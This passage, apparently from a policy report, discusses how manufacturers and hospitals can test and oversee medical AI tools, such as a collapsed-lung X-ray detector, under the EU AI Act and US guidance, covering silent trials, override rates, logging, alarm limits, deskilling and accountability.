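### Manufacturers' objections about cost and duplication

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework "poorly calibrated, in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device manufacturers, but the warning is reasonable. If a tool would help doctors find more collapsed lungs, each month of delay means more missed diagnoses.

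By a rough calculation, paying doctors for the readings alone might cost €44,000. Suppose thirty doctors each read 44 missed cases with the tool and 44 without it. To keep errors from becoming too obvious, missed cases make up a tenth of the images, so each doctor reads 880. At a minute per image, the readings take 440 hours in total, paid at €100 an hour. Recruitment, preparation and analysis would add to the cost, as would any extra readings needed because one doctor's judgements resemble each other.

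Getting enough images may be harder than getting enough doctors. A tool with 90% sensitivity misses 44 of about 440 collapsed lungs, and finding that many cases would take some 22,000 consecutive X-rays. Archives can supply these cases faster, but they may not be typical. Several manufacturers could share a collection of difficult X-rays, which would help small companies most. Langer and colleagues expect uncertainty about compliance to be especially hard on firms without a compliance department.

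Some manufacturers argue that repeatedly reviewing similar devices is wasteful. In October 2025 a petitioner asked the FDA to conditionally exempt four types of radiology software from the 510(k) process. One type moves urgent cases up the queue, as the collapsed-lung tool does. The petitioner described an "innovation gap" in American radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

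The FDA refused a request to exempt radiology AI devices in a letter of 1 April 2026. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency cited varying performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. On 16 September, the FDA listed another notice on exempting such devices, so the refusal may not be final.

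The agency's reasons are sound for this kind of software. Two tools with the same purpose can miss different patients, as the differences between scanners and patient groups showed. Doctors may also trust one tool's screen more than another's. Evidence about one product is therefore a poor guide to whether doctors will catch a competitor's errors.

The complaint about duplication is more convincing when two authorities ask for the same evidence about the same device. A comparative study of the collapsed-lung tool could support the usability file and clinical evaluation under the MDR, the oversight assessment under the AI Act, and a US application. Reviewers should accept one study for all of these if the software version, users and workflow match. If only the users differ, a smaller study with local doctors could check whether the result still holds.

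## What a hospital should check before and after it starts using a device

A manufacturer's study measures how often clinicians at particular hospitals caught a device's errors. A hospital that buys the device has different patients, scanners and night staffing, so it has to check whether those results hold locally, and keep checking as conditions change.

### The hospital's duties under Article 26

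Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The duties below come from the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The right-hand column lists suggested evidence for a hospital to show an inspector.

| Duty | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Use the device according to its instructions | A monthly count of children's X-rays sent to a tool meant for adults |
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Test results, a rota of named people, and time on the rota for the work |
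| Ensure that any input data the hospital controls are relevant and representative | A check that blood results reach the deterioration predictor in the right units |
| Monitor the device, report risks and serious incidents, and suspend use if it may present a risk | Written alarm limits and a record of what happened when the device crossed them |
| Keep the logs under the hospital's control for at least six months | A successful export of last month's log |

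The law lets the hospital organise its own resources for oversight and sets no staffing level. But if the device's instructions require a doctor to read every image, the hospital can't skip that step to save time.

Six months of logs is not enough for many devices. A lung cancer that an X-ray tool misses may not be discovered for a year or more, and by then the hospital may have deleted the record of what the tool displayed. The article requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which is a good reason to keep such logs much longer.

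Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, but only for systems listed in Annex III. Most hospital patients therefore have no right under Article 26 to be told that a tool processed their X-ray.

A hospital can also take on the manufacturer's duties by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital could become a provider this way if a ward starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank emergency patients.

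The hospital's duties, like the manufacturer's, apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page. The exemption for unchanged devices already on the market also covers hospitals. The checks below are worth doing whether or not these duties apply.

### Whether Article 27 applies to medical devices

In *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) offer healthcare facilities a ten-step roadmap, from setting up a governance committee to continuous monitoring. The third step is a fundamental rights impact assessment, which they say hospitals must conduct for every high-risk system.

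A hospital has no duty to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 for an ordinary X-ray tool or deterioration predictor. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the amended text of Article 27, which covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(2), meaning those listed in Annex III. A device that is high-risk because a notified body must assess it falls under Article 6(1) instead.

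Emergency triage software is the difficult case because it may fall under both paragraphs. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines as applying both routes at once, which would make Article 27 apply. But *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a sentence from the draft that classifies such devices under Article 6(1) and doesn't mention the other route. Until the Commission settles this, a hospital that buys a triage device would be wise to do the Article 27 assessment.

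The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk duties, so the roadmap's date of August 2026 is no longer correct. The roadmap is also wrong that manufacturers must give hospitals the full technical file. The Act requires manufacturers to keep that file for the authorities, and entitles hospitals only to the instructions for use. A hospital that wants more has to require it in the contract.

A voluntary assessment can still be useful for finding problems. In the roadmap's invented example, an oncology centre learns that developers trained its breast cancer software mainly on North American and European patients. The centre tells clinicians to apply "extra scrutiny" to patients of Asian or African descent and logs their overrides. This remedy is weak because nobody checks whether the instruction helps clinicians catch more errors.

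### American guidance and the number of hospitals that test

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry, published guidance for American hospitals. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) summarises its recommendations. A hospital should have an AI committee, validate tools on local data before use, monitor them more often the closer they are to patient care, and report safety events confidentially to an independent body.

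The guidance is voluntary, and so is the certification that the Joint Commission based on it in 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH becomes first health system to earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a hospital network that July. The certificate covers a hospital's governance, monitoring and training. It does not validate individual products, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital could still be using an X-ray tool that fails on one of its scanners.

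*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports how many American hospitals test their models. The table covers hospitals that used predictive AI within their record systems.

| Hospitals that evaluated | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
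| Bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| All or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |
| At least a few models after launch | Not asked | 79% |

In 2024, 76% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system tested all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals.

These figures probably overstate how well hospitals check their models. Only 51% of those surveyed replied, 15% of the users didn't know whether anyone had tested accuracy, and the models included ones for billing and scheduling. A hospital could count a quick look at 20 cases as an evaluation. The survey also covered only the models, so it doesn't show how many hospitals had checked whether staff catch the models' errors.

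### Questions to put to the manufacturer

Before buying, a hospital should ask how the manufacturer validated the device and checked it for bias, and whether it will support a local validation. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* lists these among the questions in the American guidance. For oversight, the hospital needs to ask more:

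- How accurate is the device on our models of scanner, and how many positive cases is that based on?
- How many clinicians did you show wrong outputs, and what share did they reject?
- Which patients does the device most often get wrong?
- Who holds the logs, and can we export them with the underlying scores?
- How much notice will we get of an update, and can we return to the old version?

The last two belong in the contract. If the device runs on the manufacturer's servers, the hospital may not control the logs, and it only has to keep logs that it controls. The oncology centre in the roadmap also requires the supplier to explain the cause of any high-priority incident within 48 hours, and it delays each update until a data scientist has read the new validation report.

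If a manufacturer refuses to answer the question about wrong outputs, or has never tested this, the hospital can still buy the device. It should then plan a longer supervised launch, because the first test will be on its own patients.

### A silent trial on local patients

In a silent trial, the device processes live cases, but the staff treating those patients don't see its outputs. This lets the hospital check things it can't check with stored images, such as whether the scanner sends the right file and whether the result arrives before the doctor has finished.

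The roadmap's oncology centre runs 100 past cases through its software. For the collapsed-lung tool, 100 consecutive X-rays would include about two collapsed lungs, while a three-month trial at the invented hospital would cover about 2,500 X-rays and 50 collapsed lungs.

Fifty cases are too few to confirm a sensitivity of 90% precisely, but they are enough to reveal a serious local failure. Suppose the hospital decides beforehand to halt the launch if the tool finds fewer than 40 of the 50. The hospital would wrongly reject a tool with 90% sensitivity about 1% of the time. If sensitivity on the local scanners were only 66%, about the level of the mammography program on Philips images, the hospital would halt the launch about 97% of the time. It would miss a drop to 80% more than half the time, so it has to keep measuring after launch.

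With a specificity of 98%, the tool would flag about 50 healthy patients during the trial. A radiologist could manage the work of reviewing those images, along with any real collapses that the first doctor overlooked. The radiologist should do this every day, because if the hidden output is right and the doctor was wrong, the hospital cannot wait until the trial ends to act on it.

The tool and the doctor will miss some of the same collapsed lungs, which makes the tool look better than it is. The hospital can find a few of these cases by searching for patients who return within a week.

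The hospital should also use the trial to record how staff perform without the device, because it can't reconstruct that baseline later. It should measure how many collapsed lungs doctors find, how long they take and how long patients wait.

### Staffing, training and a test of competence

The hospital can now calculate how much work oversight will take. Suppose the silent trial of a deterioration predictor produces 40 alerts per shift on one ward, and a proper bedside check takes five minutes. The checks would take 200 minutes of nursing time per shift, which is more than three hours. If the ward's nurses don't have that time, the hospital can raise the alert threshold, hire someone or decide not to use the device. If it starts using the device anyway, staff would have to silence alerts they have no time to check.

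The rota should also name a deputy. An overseer who is in the resuscitation room for an hour can't supervise the X-ray queue.

Training can draw on the local errors from the silent trial. Dennstädt and colleagues recommend practice cases that include known failures. They note that the Act does not require a formal certificate, but hospitals must be able to demonstrate competence, which attendance records do not do.

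Like the manufacturer's study, a competence test should mix wrong outputs with correct ones. But such a test is a poor measure of how well an individual doctor spots errors. If each doctor sees eight wrong outputs and must catch at least six, a doctor who catches 70% in the long run would fail about 45% of the time. It is fairer to set individual pass marks only for knowledge, such as which patients the instructions exclude and how to stop the tool. The hospital can combine everyone's results on the wrong outputs to judge whether the department is ready.

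### A limited launch

The hospital should start using the device in one department and have a second doctor read a share of the images without seeing the device's output. It should include some nights and weekends before extending the device to other departments, because a launch that covers only weekday mornings tests oversight when it is easiest.

If departments start using the device a few weeks apart, the hospital can compare those using it with those still waiting. If missed diagnoses rise in both groups in January, flu season is a more likely cause than the device.

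### Why the override rate says little

Many hospitals would monitor oversight by counting how often staff reject the device's output. The oncology centre in the roadmap, for example, reports override rates to its board every quarter. Two hypothetical hospitals illustrate what override rates can miss.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
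| Wrong outputs | 200 | 800 |
| Wrong outputs that staff overrode | 180 (90%) | 160 (20%) |
| Correct outputs that staff overrode | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs that staff accepted | 20 | 640 |

The boards of both hospitals see an override rate of 2%, but patients at Hospital B are exposed to 32 times as many uncorrected errors. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If overrides double, the device may have become worse, or staff may have become more alert or more irritated. The oncology centre also tracks how often the software agrees with the doctors' final decision. This measure is ambiguous too, because doctors who copy the software always agree with it.

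Reviewing overrides reveals little of the difference between the two hospitals, because nearly all of it is in the outputs that staff accepted. In a sample of 50 overrides from each hospital, reviewers would find about 45 justified at Hospital A and 40 at Hospital B.

The hospital should therefore draw a random sample of accepted outputs and have a second clinician judge those cases without seeing the device's output or the first clinician's decision. About 0.2% of accepted outputs are wrong at Hospital A and 6.5% at Hospital B. A sample of 100 would contain two or more errors about 2% of the time at Hospital A and 99% of the time at Hospital B. At two minutes per case, reading the sample would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

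Combining the two samples gives an estimate of how many errors staff catch. Suppose Hospital B finds six errors among 100 accepted outputs, and 80% of its overrides turn out to be justified. That implies staff accepted about 590 errors and caught 160, a catch rate of 21%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be from roughly 10% to 40%, but even 40% would mean that staff miss most errors. Rarer errors require much larger samples, as with devices that clear scans by themselves.

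Later diagnoses provide a second check that takes almost no staff time. A computer can search for patients whose X-ray had no flag but who had a chest drain or a CT-confirmed collapse within a week. If the search finds one in ten accepted errors, it would find two at Hospital A and 64 at Hospital B. The search will always undercount, because some patients go to another hospital and some small collapses heal unnoticed.

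### What the log needs to contain

All of these checks require the right records. To measure oversight, a hospital needs to record a few more items than Shojaei and colleagues list for their prostate software.

| Log entry | Question that it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time the output appeared and time of the clinician's decision | Did the clinician have a chance to look? |
| The clinician's decision, including when it agrees with the device | Which outputs did staff accept? |
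| Clinician's role and shift, stored under a code | Is oversight weaker at night or among junior staff? |
| Reason for an override, from a short list | Was the output wrong, or correct but already known? |
| Alert threshold in force | Did a local setting cause the change? |
| Refused images, delays and failures | Was the device working at the time? |
| Link to later scans, procedures and diagnoses | Which accepted outputs were wrong? |

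A log that records only clicks on an "override" button will miss cases where a doctor disagrees with a flag and ignores it. Decision times are informative but easy to misread. A decision made two seconds after the image opens is suspicious, but a ten-minute delay may mean either careful thought or a phone call.

Managers should look at catch rates by department or shift rather than rank individual doctors. Doctors who think a low override rate looks careless can raise it by rejecting a few harmless outputs, which would make the log less useful.

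### Alarm limits and rules for suspension

Under the American guidance, hospitals should watch for drift, a change in performance after release. The number of flags is the easiest thing to watch. With the accuracy figures used above, the collapsed-lung tool would flag about 31 X-rays a month at the invented hospital. Chance alone would rarely take the monthly number below 15 or above 47, so the hospital could use those as alarm limits.

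These limits would catch a scanner upgrade that doubled the number of flags. They would almost certainly miss a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, because monthly flags would drop only from 31 to 28. A stable count therefore doesn't prove that the device still works, so the hospital also needs the search of later diagnoses and the blinded sample. It should chart flags separately for each scanner.

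Staff tend to report a frozen screen sooner than a missed diagnosis. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list false negatives, drift and delays as possible failures or malfunctions of an AI system. The definition is meant for classifying products, but hospitals could sensibly use it in their incident forms too.

Article 26 requires a hospital to suspend a device when it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may present a risk. People find that judgement hard to make at three in the morning about a tool that everyone relies on, so the hospital should write its rules beforehand. For the collapsed-lung tool, they might be:

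- If monthly flags for any scanner cross a limit, a named radiologist investigates within one working day.
- If the software version changes without notice, the tool stops until it has passed a rerun of the stored local cases.
- If two patients in a month go home with a collapsed lung that neither the tool nor the doctor found, the tool stops until the committee has reviewed both cases.
- Any senior doctor on duty can stop the tool without asking permission.

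The third rule would sometimes stop a tool that is working as expected, because the tool misses about 20 collapsed lungs a year and doctors don't find all of those cases. The hospital has to decide how many such interruptions it will accept. Partial suspension makes this decision easier. In the roadmap's example, a clinical lead can switch off the software's recommendations while the software continues to display patient data. A radiology department could likewise stop a tool for one scanner only.

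### Loss of skill

Suspending a device is safe only if staff can still do the work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help them spot polyps. After its introduction, doctors performed some colonoscopies with AI and others without. The study compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

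Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so it does not prove that AI caused the decline. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not cover. The centres also recorded 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, and 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been busier. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, and the doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without AI. That would be easier to reverse but no safer for patients on those days.

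If the effect is real, it undermines any test that compares doctors' detection with and without the tool. If doctors' unaided skill fell by the same proportion as in Poland, they would find only about 11 of the 20 collapsed lungs that the tool misses, down from 14. A new comparison might show no difference with and without the tool, because both rates had fallen. The hospital would see the loss only by comparing doctors' current performance with the baseline from before the launch.

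Twice a year, a hospital could have doctors read a set of 40 stored X-rays without the tool. It could also schedule some ordinary shifts without it. Patients seen on those shifts lose any benefit the tool provides, so a second doctor should read their images promptly. Trainees need particular attention because they may never have acquired the skill that, according to the risk file, they will use to catch errors.

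### What hospitals need from evaluation methods

Palmieri and colleagues point out that nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that the joint guidance may be "aspirational" for many of them. A method that needs a statistician and 10,000 cases is no use to a hospital that small.

Small hospitals need tests that work with a few dozen local cases. The rule of 40 out of 50 is an example, because it is meant only to detect whether the device has failed badly, and the manufacturer provides the precise accuracy figures. A rural hospital with ten collapsed lungs a year has too few cases even for that rule. It would have to rely on archived cases or pool its results with hospitals that use the same scanners and software version.

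Hospitals also need methods that take little staff time. Automatic searches of later diagnoses suit them better than large reading studies. Someone has to build the search, but manufacturers or record-system suppliers could do so once for all their customers.

Standard reports would help hospitals of every size if they gave results for the same definitions, scanner types and patient groups, along with the share of wrong outputs that clinicians caught. Manufacturers should also supply alarm limits for the number of flags, because they know how that number varies across dozens of hospitals, while a single hospital has to guess from three months of data.

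Palmieri and colleagues also question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work, since hospitals rely on state licensing instead of re-examining every doctor's competence. CHAI has proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms. The Trump administration opposes it, and critics worry that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant suppliers. If the laboratories were independent, they could spare hospitals much of the accuracy testing. But they could not check one hospital's scanner settings or its night staff, so each hospital would still need a short local trial.

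### Who is accountable when oversight is impossible

Suppose a hospital assigns an emergency doctor to oversee the collapsed-lung tool. She has a minute for each X-ray between patients, and nobody has told her that the tool misses half of the small collapses in patients lying down. When the tool doesn't flag one patient's X-ray, she accepts the result, and the patient goes home with a collapsed lung.

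The hospital has failed in its duty under Article 26 because it assigned oversight to someone without the necessary training or support. The article places no duty on that person. Dennstädt and colleagues give the maximum fine for breaching high-risk obligations as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

Even after a fine, national negligence law determines who compensates the patient, and a court may still ask whether a reasonable doctor would have seen the collapse. Palmieri and colleagues expect the joint guidance to influence what US courts regard as reasonable care. A doctor could cite it to argue that the hospital was responsible, while a small hospital that couldn't afford to follow it might be in difficulty.

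Doctors can face blame for ignoring a device as well as for following it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that where a tool has been shown to reduce errors, declining to use it without justification is a professional failure. They also want clinicians to keep the authority to override it. Both demands are reasonable if a doctor has time to check the tool's output and knows its limits, but otherwise she has to guess when it is wrong.

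The roadmap's example makes final decisions the "sole responsibility of the human clinician", even though the hospital chose the software and the supplier decided what it would display. Green warned about this arrangement, in which a person without real control takes the blame for a flawed system.

It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to control. The manufacturer should answer for limits it knew about and did not disclose, the hospital for workload, training and the decision to keep using the device, and the doctor for missing what she had the time and information to see. To apply this division, a hospital can put each oversight assignment in writing, including the minutes allowed per case, the information provided and the overseer's power to stop the device. The overseer should be able to report, without penalty, that a shift did not meet those terms. If the hospital keeps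 using the device as these reports accumulate, they will give investigators a dated record of who knew that nobody could oversee it.
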